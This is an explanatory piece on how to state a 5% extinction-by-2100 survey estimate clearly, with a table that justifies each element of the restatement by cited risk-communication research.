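"There is a 5% chance of extinction by 2100" doesn't say whose estimate it is. One source that fits the sentence exactly is the 2022 survey of college graduates. A fuller version could read:

In a 2022 survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was a 5% chance (1 in 20) that humans will go extinct by 2100, which leaves a 95% chance that they won't. When researchers asked the graduates again in a different way, their median was 1 in 15 million. Also in 2022, a group of experts gave a median of 6%, and a group of people with strong forecasting records gave 1%. A 5% chance is between the chances of getting four and five heads in a row with a fair coin. It is higher than the chance of rolling a double six with two dice (3%) and lower than the chance of drawing an ace from a pack of cards (8%).

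| Part of the statement | Reason for including it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The source | A degree of belief belongs to somebody | Judgment |
| 5%, without decimals | People remember whole percentages better | One large study |
| 1 in 20, after the percentage | It balances a format that can make risks seem small | Partly evidence |
| 95% chance of no extinction | It offsets the effect of naming only the bad outcome | Moderate evidence |
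| Other estimates | A single number hides the disagreement | Judgment |
| Four to five heads | People can try it with a coin | Judgment |
| Dice and cards | They place 5% between two known chances | Judgment |

The 1 in 20 is the most debatable part. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* suggests giving both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator, which here would be "50 in 1,000". That would avoid the extra alarm of the 1-in-N form, but it is unclear what the 1,000 would count. A writer who uses 1 in 20 should at least not use it alone.

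The 95% comes second because people often think a bad outcome is less likely when they read only the chance of avoiding it, although half of the eight main comparisons found no such effect. In the COVID-19 study, people liked reading the chance of survival and found it less worrying, but they may have understood it less well. The study recommends stating the chance of death first, then translating it once into the chance of survival. For extinction, the 95% also needs careful wording, because it includes futures in which billions of people die and some survive.

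Giving the other estimates also has a drawback. Ancker and colleagues find weak evidence that people answer questions about a chance more accurately when they see one number instead of a range. The restatement therefore gives the 5% first, then each of the other estimates, saying who gave it. "Between 1 in 15 million and 6%" would be shorter, but it would hide that the 5% and the 1 in 15 million came from the same survey sample.

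The coin comparison is included because it is easy to try, but no one has shown that it improves understanding. The choice of dice and cards is also a judgment. Other risks of death would seem more relevant, but they evoke fears of their own, Russian roulette more than most. A single comparison could also bias the reader, since 5% looks huge next to the chance of a lightning strike and modest next to a coin toss. Using one event that is somewhat more likely than 5% and one that is somewhat less likely gives the reader less reason to see 5% as huge or modest.
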